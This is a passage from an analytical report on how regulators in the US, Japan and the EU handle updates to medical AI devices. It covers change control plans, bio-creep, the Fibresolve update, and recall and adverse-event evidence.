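The FDA had therefore chosen to approve changes in advance, with monitoring as a supplement. Some critics thought it should have put monitoring first.

### The case for monitoring

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "update problem" for the choice between authorising one fixed version of an algorithm and authorising an algorithm that can change. It argues that regulators should concentrate on continuous monitoring and risk assessment more than on plans for future changes.

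Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks. Covariate shift and concept drift can make either kind unreliable. So can instability, where a small difference in the data leads to a very different result and similar patients receive different advice. In their view, regulators should check that an algorithm is reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike, whether or not its code has changed.

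Gerke and colleagues went further, arguing that even if an algorithm stays locked, the people and institutions around it can change. A regulator might authorise a tool on the understanding that doctors can overrule it, but doctors may rarely do so if an insurer pays only for the treatment the tool recommends. They also reconsidered an example from the FDA's 2019 paper, an intensive care alarm that is retrained to warn staff 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable. Staff may start to ignore the retrained alarm if they see no sign of trouble when it sounds, even though it detects as many emergencies as the old version and raises no more false alarms.

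Applied fully, this view might require regulators to approve a tool separately for each hospital, with checks on staffing, training and insurance. Gerke and colleagues accept that this is impractical. They suggest smaller steps, such as trials in ordinary clinics, training for users and regular reviews of how doctors use a tool.

Babic and colleagues are right that a locked algorithm's results can still change. Their case for giving less weight to advance plans is less convincing, because monitoring works only when someone soon learns the correct answer. Feng and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for early cancer in which researchers compare the result with any diagnosis a doctor makes over the next 30 months. A bad update to such a test could mislead patients for two years before researchers detected the problem. The result may also influence which patients doctors examine further,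 and so which cancers they find.

Monitoring was still weak in 2026. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. A regulator that relied on this database could miss a decline in either a locked tool or one that keeps learning.

### How small losses add up

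An algorithm that changes can get worse for ordinary reasons. Feng and colleagues mention makers who simplify a product so that it needs less information, repeatedly fit it too closely to their training data, or train it on patients unlike those it will later be used on. Makers may also have commercial reasons to release a new version that is no better, since rivals find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

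Regulators can test each update before it goes into use, but they cannot sensibly require every update to be better in every respect. They therefore allow a small loss in performance, called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points of sensitivity, and the regulator compares each update only with the version it replaces.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
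|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 77% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 74% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Update 3 | 71% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Update 4 | 68% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Update 5 | 65% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five updates can pass even though, among 1,000 patients with the disease, the original tool misses 200 and the fifth update misses 350. In the worst case, the total loss is the margin multiplied by the number of updates, so five updates could add up to a loss of 50 points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", and it can also happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

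Larger trials do not help. An update normally passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss of 10 points. The first update in the table would pass roughly nine times out of ten with about 720 diseased patients for each version, and almost every time with several thousand, because a 3-point loss is within the 10-point margin.

A second problem is that repeated submissions make it more likely that a bad update will pass by chance. If a test passes 5% of unacceptable updates, and a maker submits 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Software makers can submit updates far more often than drug companies can develop new drugs.

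Feng and colleagues simulated both problems. Their test was stricter than the one in the table. The margin was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, and each update also had to improve on the old version in at least one of them. In one simulation, every proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so both were 1.25 points lower after two updates. When the test compared each proposal only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

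### Approval rules that prevent bio-creep

One remedy is to compare every update with the original. In the example with the 10-point margin, the fourth update would fail because it is 12 points worse than the original, and the tool would stay at 71%. But this rule does not protect improvements. If the tool had improved to 90%, later updates could lower it to 70%.

Feng and colleagues therefore tested a rule that compares each proposal with every version approved so far. The test starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure. It uses only data collected after the maker proposed the update, so the maker cannot fit the update to that data. Under this rule, a tool that had reached 90% could not fall below 80%, apart from errors due to chance.

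To limit those errors, the rule caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 over any 15 rounds of proposals. If the maker proposes one update per round and the rule divides this allowance equally, each test may pass a bad update only a little over 1% of the time, compared with 5% under the simpler rules. Each test then needs roughly 50% more patients to have the same chance of approving a good update, and collecting their data takes time.

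The simulations show both the protection and its drawback. The first two columns of results give sensitivity at the end of the period, and the last gives average sensitivity over the whole period, which is lower when good updates arrive late.

| Approval rule | Updates keep getting worse: final | Updates alternately improve and worsen: final | Updates mostly improve: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
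| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Only the strictest of the rules that allow updates did well in both of the first two simulations. In the third, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, some sooner than others. Sensitivity under strict testing averaged about 10 points lower than under approving everything, but only about 2 points lower than under the simpler tests. Never updating was by far the worst choice, but this simulation exaggerates the disadvantage of locking because its first model had learned from only 20 patients and had unusual room to improve. A mature product would gain less from each update.

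Comparing a proposal with all earlier versions also requires running the old versions on new patients. A company that rents a general-purpose model over the internet can do this only while the supplier keeps the old versions available.

A more fundamental weakness is that the protection assumes a version that is better today will still be better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which the ranking of versions kept changing. The proposed updates were worse on average but sometimes looked better for a while, and the strict rule approved some of them. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a tool that never changed. The earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same source and that source never changes, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses. Such drift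 is a main reason for updating a medical algorithm, but it can also undermine the test meant to keep updates safe.

Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic rule of this kind can control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. They suggested that experts could examine a device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving changes in between. During these reviews, the experts could also check whether patients and medical practice had changed too much for the earlier comparisons to hold.

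## How does a predetermined change control plan work?

A predetermined change control plan lets a medical device manufacturer make the changes it lists without a new application, provided the manufacturer tests them as the plan specifies. The FDA approves the tests in advance and normally doesn't see the results before an update reaches patients.

### The legal basis

When the FDA proposed these plans in 2019, it warned that it might need new powers. Congress provided them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, which the U.S. Code reproduces, applies to medical devices in general and doesn't mention AI. It removes the need for a new application when a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, but it also sets limits:

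- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.
- A device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device that its maker compared it with.
- The FDA may require the plan to cover labelling, performance requirements and warnings to be sent out if the device stops working as intended.
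- Nobody can seek 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with a version changed under a plan. Only the version the FDA examined counts.

The last rule prevents a form of bio-creep between products, in which manufacturers compare each new device with a slightly worse version that no regulator has seen. A changed version can serve as a comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

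FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The agency finalised this guidance in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*) and kept the same three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that takes another approach has to persuade the FDA that it satisfies the law.

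A maker can propose a plan through any of the three main routes to market, either in its first application or in a later one for a device already on sale. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the maker can't fix, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. The FDA also considers how well the maker controls its design and manufacturing. It must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the maker's manufacturing breaks the quality rules, and it may refuse one for a 510(k) device if the breach could seriously endanger health. These controls matter more than usual under a plan, because the maker uses its own quality system to do much of the checking that the FDA would otherwise do.

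### Description of modifications

In the first part, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes. A change described only as "improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because nobody could design a test for it in advance.

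The FDA checks whether it can judge each change before the maker has made it. Three kinds may be suitable:

- Better measured performance, for example from retraining on new data of the same type.
- Changes to the inputs, such as accepting scans from another manufacturer's machine or adding the patient's age.
- Limited changes in use, such as a claim about a group of patients who were already within the authorised population but for whom the maker previously had too little data.

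Every change must keep the device within its intended use. It should normally also not alter the indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA allows some exceptions, such as specifying that a device works with an additional component. The agency softened its position on this after companies asked for more flexibility, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

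The FDA's guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Change the plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use with more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
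| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancer | Faster detection without a loss of accuracy | Use in patients outside the intended population |

In the alarm example, the maker discovers by chance that its retrained model can predict instability before it begins and is otherwise as accurate as before. The maker must still submit a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. This requirement is sensible because, as Gerke and colleagues warned in 2020, nurses might respond quite differently to an alarm about a patient who still looks well.

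### The modification protocol

The second part is usually the most demanding. For each change on the list, the maker must explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.

| Step | What the maker writes | What the FDA checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how test cases will stay hidden from developers | Whether the cases represent the patients who will use the device, and whether the test is independent of the training |
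| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a fall in accuracy | Whether the methods are well defined and suit the planned change |
| Testing | The measures, sample size, statistical tests and pass marks | Whether a pass would show that the whole device is still safe and effective |
| Release | How the maker will install the update, inform users, change the labelling and monitor results | Whether users will understand the new version, and whether the maker can detect and correct problems |

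The pass marks must be set before the maker runs the test. In the intensive care example, the maker has to show a significant fall in false alarms and a sensitivity within a specified margin of the original device's.

The FDA wants makers to test each new version against both the original and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original limits bio-creep but doesn't protect later improvements. A maker's plan could protect them by using the stricter rule that Feng and colleagues tested, which compares each proposed version with every version approved so far.

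Makers should also explain what they will do if they reuse test cases. Developers who know how earlier versions did may, even without meaning to, choose designs that suit those cases. For the release of an update, the FDA asks whether a hospital can decline it, whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version, and whether patients will learn if the new version would have given them a different result.

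### The impact assessment

The third part sets out the benefits and risks of the plan as a whole. The maker compares the unchanged device with the device after each individual change, considers possible harm and bias, and explains how the protocol's tests would control the risks. The maker must also discuss how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

Two changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose the skin lesion software gets permission to work with new phones and to retrain on more photographs. If nearly all the added photographs come from old phones, retraining could improve the average result but make the software worse on the new phones. The FDA would look for a test that could detect this, such as one with a separate pass mark for each type of phone.

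### Automatic and site-specific updates

A plan can include updates that software installs without human review. The FDA says only that it "will consider" them, taking into account the risk of the device and its own experience with similar plans. It suggests that makers limit how far an automatic update may go and discuss such updates with the agency before submitting an application.

A predetermined change control plan still places substantial limits on continuously learning algorithms. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) points out that the maker must verify and validate the entire device for each change. An algorithm that learned every night would need nightly tests on a reliable set of new cases with correct diagnoses. The law firm calls the requirement a significant barrier and warns that companies may not recover the cost of developing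 such products. The barrier seems justified for most diagnostic software, since without those tests nobody would know whether the latest version was better or worse.

Updates can also differ between hospitals or patients. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling must describe the version each site has. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition at certain sites. The maker tests the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and harmful events, and installs the update only where it applies. Site-specific versions are harder to supervise than a single national one, because a fault at one hospital may affect too few patients to stand out in the maker's overall figures.

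### When a change fails its test or departs from the plan

If an update misses its pass marks, the maker must record the failure and may not release the update. The FDA makes an exception for failures it calls resolvable, which allows the maker to repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify, but a model that missed too many cases would not. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA added this distinction to the final guidance.

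The exception is reasonable, but it relies on the maker being honest about why the test failed. Repeating a test gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck, so the FDA's inspectors would need to see the failed attempts too.

A change may also fall outside the plan. What happens next depends on how:

- If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules on device changes apply.
- If the plan lists the change but the maker didn't follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new application. In the ventilator example, this happens because the maker had to use a different method of establishing the correct answer.
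- If the maker wants to change the plan itself, it normally has to apply for that too.

A maker that releases a significant change without the necessary permission is selling what US law calls an adulterated and misbranded device. The FDA can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product. Makers may skip planned changes or submit an ordinary application instead of using the plan.

The FDA doesn't routinely review updates that followed the plan, even when the maker later submits another application. It asks only for a summary of those updates, so that it knows how the current device performs. A mistake in the protocol can therefore affect every update made under it.

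### Fibresolve: the first version and its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to tell them apart. The software analyses a CT scan and reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". A team of specialists considers this output along with the patient's other results.

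The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 through the De Novo route, but with reservations. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency disagreed with the main tests in the maker's study. The maker had compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel following strict criteria, which found only 13% of cases, but had judged its specificity against a fixed threshold of 80% instead of the panel's 96%. The FDA considered this statistically unsound because each choice favoured the software. It also worried that the scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment. It concluded that the software offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study once it was on the market.

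The maker, Imvaria, later applied to add a change plan. The FDA received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than the scan. Each new version must be at least non-inferior, under the same statistical standards as the original application. The plan therefore uses standards that the FDA had criticised about a year earlier.

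### Testing version 2

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. It presents the plan as part of the original authorisation, but FDA records show that the agency cleared the plan separately. Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 keeps that model and adds a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. The software combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1.

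The update used two of the three permitted kinds of change, a new architecture and new inputs. Imvaria trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one. It then ran both versions on the 300 patients, 83 with the disease and 217 without, from the study that supported the original authorisation.

| | Version 1 (95% interval) | Version 2 (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) |
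|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (31.0 to 51.7) | 44.6% (34.4 to 55.3) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (81.5 to 90.5) | 88.0% (83.0 to 91.7) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The non-inferiority margin was 10 points. The lower ends of the two intervals for the difference are −1.2 and −0.5, so version 2 passed easily. This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 on patients like these.

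The comparison is weak evidence that version 2 is better, and both intervals for the difference include zero. Version 2 correctly identified 37 people with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 people without it, compared with 29. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 from their own paired test, but that figure seems to come from both versions having flagged 63 patients, and it doesn't show that they were right equally often.

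The result is even less certain for the scans Fibresolve is meant to analyse. Its labelling requires image slices no more than 3 millimetres thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. Among them, sensitivity rose from 55.0% (39.8 to 69.3) to 57.5% (42.2 to 71.5), or one more case found out of 40. Specificity rose from 82.5% (73.7 to 88.8) to 84.5% (76.0 to 90.4), or two fewer false alarms among the other 97. Across all 300 patients, both versions found only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung function was still good, so the extra information did not help detect early disease, which is the hardest to see.

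### How demanding was the test?

A 10-point loss would have cut sensitivity from 41% to 31%, so the software would have missed about a quarter of the patients it used to find. Judging by the width of the published interval, a version that found 30 patients instead of 34 could probably still have passed.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that Imvaria based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. For sensitivity, that is 31.0%, 10 points below the measured 41.0%. The interval is wide because the study included only 83 people with the disease. A larger study would have given a narrower interval and a stricter margin, so this method sets a looser standard for makers with less data. For specificity, the margin was also 10 points, although the lower end was only about 5 points below the measured value. Imvaria's plan adds some protection by also requiring a new version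 to meet fixed thresholds of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

Because both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, a difference between them can't come from one having had easier cases. Reusing the patients is also much cheaper than running a new study. Imvaria trained version 2 on other patients, so the model didn't learn from the test patients. But the developers already knew how version 1 had done on the test set, and the result doesn't directly measure performance on new patients. The FDA's concern about old scans also remains, because version 2 was tested on the same scans. If Imvaria keeps using this test set for later versions, the results will become steadily less convincing.

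The study comes partly from Imvaria itself, which is listed among the authors' affiliations. One author, Joshua Reicher, is the company's chief executive, according to the FDA. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the study describes the gain as modest and not statistically significant. But an independent group could have chosen a stricter margin or required newer scans. The FDA's public summary of the plan mentions non-inferiority but gives no margin, so doctors reading it can't tell how much worse a new version is allowed to be.

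Version 2 is also locked, and any version 3 would have to go through the protocol again. Fibresolve therefore shows that a plan can work for an occasional, carefully defined update. It provides no evidence about algorithms that change continuously.

It is also unclear how much time the plan has saved so far. Imvaria waited 130 days for permission to make changes, and might have waited about as long for an ordinary review of version 2. A plan starts to save time with the second or third update. Because plans require so much work at the start, Ropes & Gray raised the same doubt about them in general.

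### Japan and the shared principles

Japan put a similar system into law before the US did. Since September 2020, makers have been able to ask the Japanese regulator to confirm a plan for changing an approved device. The scheme, called IDATEN, covers changes that include improvements to AI software. Before making a planned change, the maker notifies the regulator instead of applying for a new approval. Japanese regulators therefore hear about each change, whereas a US maker usually documents a change to a 510(k) device only in its own files. Notification is a small burden, and it gives a regulator a chance to notice a company that is updating its product unusually often.

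In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles for these plans. A plan should cover only specific changes within the device's intended use. Risk should guide it from beginning to end, and evidence should show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Makers should be open with users about the changes and their effects, and should monitor the device throughout its life. The principles have no legal force, and approval of a plan in one country doesn't make it valid in the others. But they give makers a reason to write one plan that could satisfy all three regulators with few alterations.

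### Changes determined in advance under EU law

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in Article 43(4). A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after sale, however, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

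The Act's general definition of a substantial modification similarly allows planned changes to systems that don't learn in use. A European equivalent of Fibresolve's second version could therefore avoid a new assessment under the Act if its maker had described the extra inputs early enough. Imvaria added its plan only after the original authorisation. Under the wording of Article 43(4), a provider that did the same might first need a new assessment.

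The Act specifies much less than the FDA does about what the provider must write. It doesn't require a separate protocol with pass marks or a comparison with the original version. An outside body doesn't always examine the planned changes, either. A notified body helps assess many medical devices, but a bank can assess its own credit-scoring system for most purposes of the Act. The bank in the loan desk example could list the changes it expects and decide for itself that the list is adequate. These rules are not yet in force because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

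Current EU device law has no direct equivalent of the FDA's plan. If a notified body has approved a device's design, the maker must generally get its approval again for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, which would often include retraining a diagnostic algorithm. The term "significant change" is used more narrowly, in the transitional rules that let older devices stay on sale for a limited time under certificates from the previous system. If the design or intended purpose of such a device changes significantly, the maker needs a certificate under the current law. EU guidance on these rules generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not an error correction that doesn't alter the device's function.

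A change can therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need a notified body's approval under medical device law. Joint EU guidance on the two laws addresses decisions about significant changes, according to Medtech Insight's *Guidance Details EU Approach On Medtech, AI Regulation Interplay*. A maker gains little from listing planned changes under one law unless the notified body accepts them in advance under both.

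## What does the record of medical AI show?

The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995, so there is a long record of what makers do with such products once they are on sale. Most of the evidence comes from the FDA's public documents, which researchers have counted and sorted in different ways. These documents are good evidence of what makers report but much weaker evidence of what happens to patients.

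### Devices and change plans

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, as updated on 4 September 2026. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product appears again when a new version is authorised. Grouping the versions together left 1,195 devices. The FDA authorised 18 entries in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About 96% went through 510(k) clearance and 76% were in radiology. A quarter are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI functions, not separate diagnostic software.

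The FDA's list is incomplete because the agency compiles it mainly by searching its documents for AI terms. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance*, examined 119 software-heavy devices that the FDA had cleared over five months. For 15 of them, the makers advertised AI features that neither the clearance summary nor the FDA's list mentioned.

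Few devices have a predetermined change control plan. Even in the highest of three counts, five in six new devices had none. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), and Innolitics counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025 (10%). The three counts can't all use the same definition, since the two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, more than the 43 found for all three years.

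The public often can't see what a plan allows. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues found all three parts of the plan, and how users would learn of changes, in the public record for only 72% of plans.

The FDA still seems committed to the approach. It recently refused a petition to let makers sell computer-aided detection software without 510(k) clearance. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* describes the refusal as confirming that the agency prefers to manage later modifications through change plans.

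The record of medical AI shows locked products with occasional updates, and no authorised device is known to keep learning in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were locked, and the updated version of Fibresolve is locked too. The FDA's list can't confirm this for every product because it doesn't record whether an algorithm learns. China's regulator does not allow learning in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a Chinese maker that retrains a device on new data must apply again if the device's performance changes by a statistically significant amount.

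### How often makers retrain

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the main study of updates, is already out of date because its data end in July 2023, before change plans were in regular use. It grouped 567 FDA authorisations into 416 devices, and counted a new authorisation as an update if the maker had compared the product with its own earlier AI device in the same category.

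Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, typically 17 months after the previous authorisation. Most updates added marketable features. Fifty-five devices gained a new task, as when fracture software for wrists was extended to ankles and elbows, and another 21 accepted a new type of input. Makers reported retraining only six devices on new data, and for three of those they did not indicate how much data they had used.

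Six is a minimum, because the documents described model changes in another 22 devices only in phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and some of these changes probably involved retraining. If all of them did, the total would be 28 devices, or just under 7%. Makers may also have retrained devices without applying to the FDA, if they judged the change too small to require it.

Wu and colleagues think makers have a stronger financial reason to add features than to improve the original model. Retraining requires new data, experts to label it, computing power and regulatory work. The study can't show which of these matters most. If the main obstacle is the cost of data, a change plan removes only part of the expense, which would help explain why so few makers have one.

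There seems to be no comparable count for later years, and one will be harder to make because a study based on applications would miss the updates that change plans are supposed to encourage. The test of Fibresolve's second version is public because its maker and outside researchers chose to write it up.

### What retraining does at old and new hospitals

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on software for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They built their own models rather than testing commercial products. The X-rays came from Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland.

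The researchers trained a model at one hospital and tested it at another. They then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from the second hospital and tested it again at both. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a collapsed lung above a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained at, then retrained at | Score at new hospital, before and after | Score at old hospital, before and after |
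|---|---|---|
| Stanford, then Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford, then NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston, then Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston, then NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH, then Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH, then Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Retraining improved performance at the new hospital and worsened it at the old one every time, though the gain from Stanford to NIH was small enough to be chance. The average gain was about 0.08 and the average loss 0.18. The gain exceeded the loss only in the last row.

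A careful maker would probably cause less damage than the experiment did. The retraining used only X-rays from the new hospital, with standard settings, and a model trained this way tends to lose what it learned before. A maker could mix in the old data or give each hospital its own version. The result is still a strong reason to test every update at the hospitals that already use the product, because a maker that tested only where it had collected new data would have seen improvement in all six cases.

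### How much evidence makers have at the start

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for 903 devices authorised by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). 510(k) clearance often does not require one. For the other 180 devices, the documents did not make clear whether there had been a study.

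Of the 505 studies, 193 looked back at existing records, 41 followed patients forward and 12 assigned patients at random. The design of the rest was unclear. Only 29% reported any information by sex and 23% by age, so a hospital with unusually old patients often could not judge whether a product suits those patients.

The studies also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Where makers gave the figures, the median study had 300 participants and four sites. The share of makers that assessed bias between groups of patients rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, but the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

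Evidence that medical AI improves patient outcomes is the scarcest. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

That count underestimates the research on these devices because it relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, which would usually miss trials that began after clearance. Not every device needs such a trial. For example, nobody would expect a manufacturer to show that a scanner's noise-reduction feature saves lives. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, because the FDA sees confidential material. The gap in published evidence matters most for software that influences treatment, where a hospital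 has to rely on the FDA's judgement without being able to check it.

### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of those events. In the US, a recall can mean a repair or a software correction as well as a withdrawal.

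About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. This comparison may overstate the difference, because most AI devices are new and have had little time for late recalls. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that makers recall 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year still looks the riskiest.

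Some recalls of AI devices do not involve the AI. Lin and colleagues list the reasons for 113 recalls. The reasons include images that software flipped left to right and radiation doses in the wrong place, but also a cracked probe handle and a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

It is less clear whether better evidence before sale prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The raw recall rate was also higher for devices with no clinical study (7.8%) than for those with one (2.6%).

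The link became much weaker once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Devices whose documents didn't mention a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices whose documents did, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Hardware probably explains part of the change. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of pure software. Physical devices have more parts that can fail, whatever studies their makers have done. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware.

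These recall rates can't show whether FDA review works, because no similar group of AI devices went on sale without review, and nobody can count the harm from products that the FDA turned away or that makers never submitted. A low rate could mean that the devices are safe, or that faults go unnoticed. Makers can also fix a fault through an ordinary software update without labeling it a recall, in which case the fault appears in neither study.

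### Why the FDA's database misses a gradual decline

Device makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Makers must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE, which it built for hardware such as stents and artificial hips.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, for a sample of 823 cleared AI devices. Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers, accounted for 594 of them. That may only mean their makers report conscientiously. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the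 number of reports.

The reports are often unreliable. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report gave any sign that the device was to blame. One injury followed a heart scan that wrongly looked normal because a human analyst had made a mistake. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

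Better paperwork would not solve the main problem, which is that a drop in a tool's accuracy is hard to recognize from individual cases. Suppose a tool finds 90 of every 100 strokes, and a new scanner lowers this to 80. The tool now misses twice as many strokes, but each one looks just like those it missed before, so a doctor who notices one has no reason to call it a malfunction. Detecting the change requires comparing the tool's answers with the final diagnoses of many patients. An 80% chance of detecting it would require data from about 200 stroke patients before the change and 200 after, which could take a single hospital a long time to collect.

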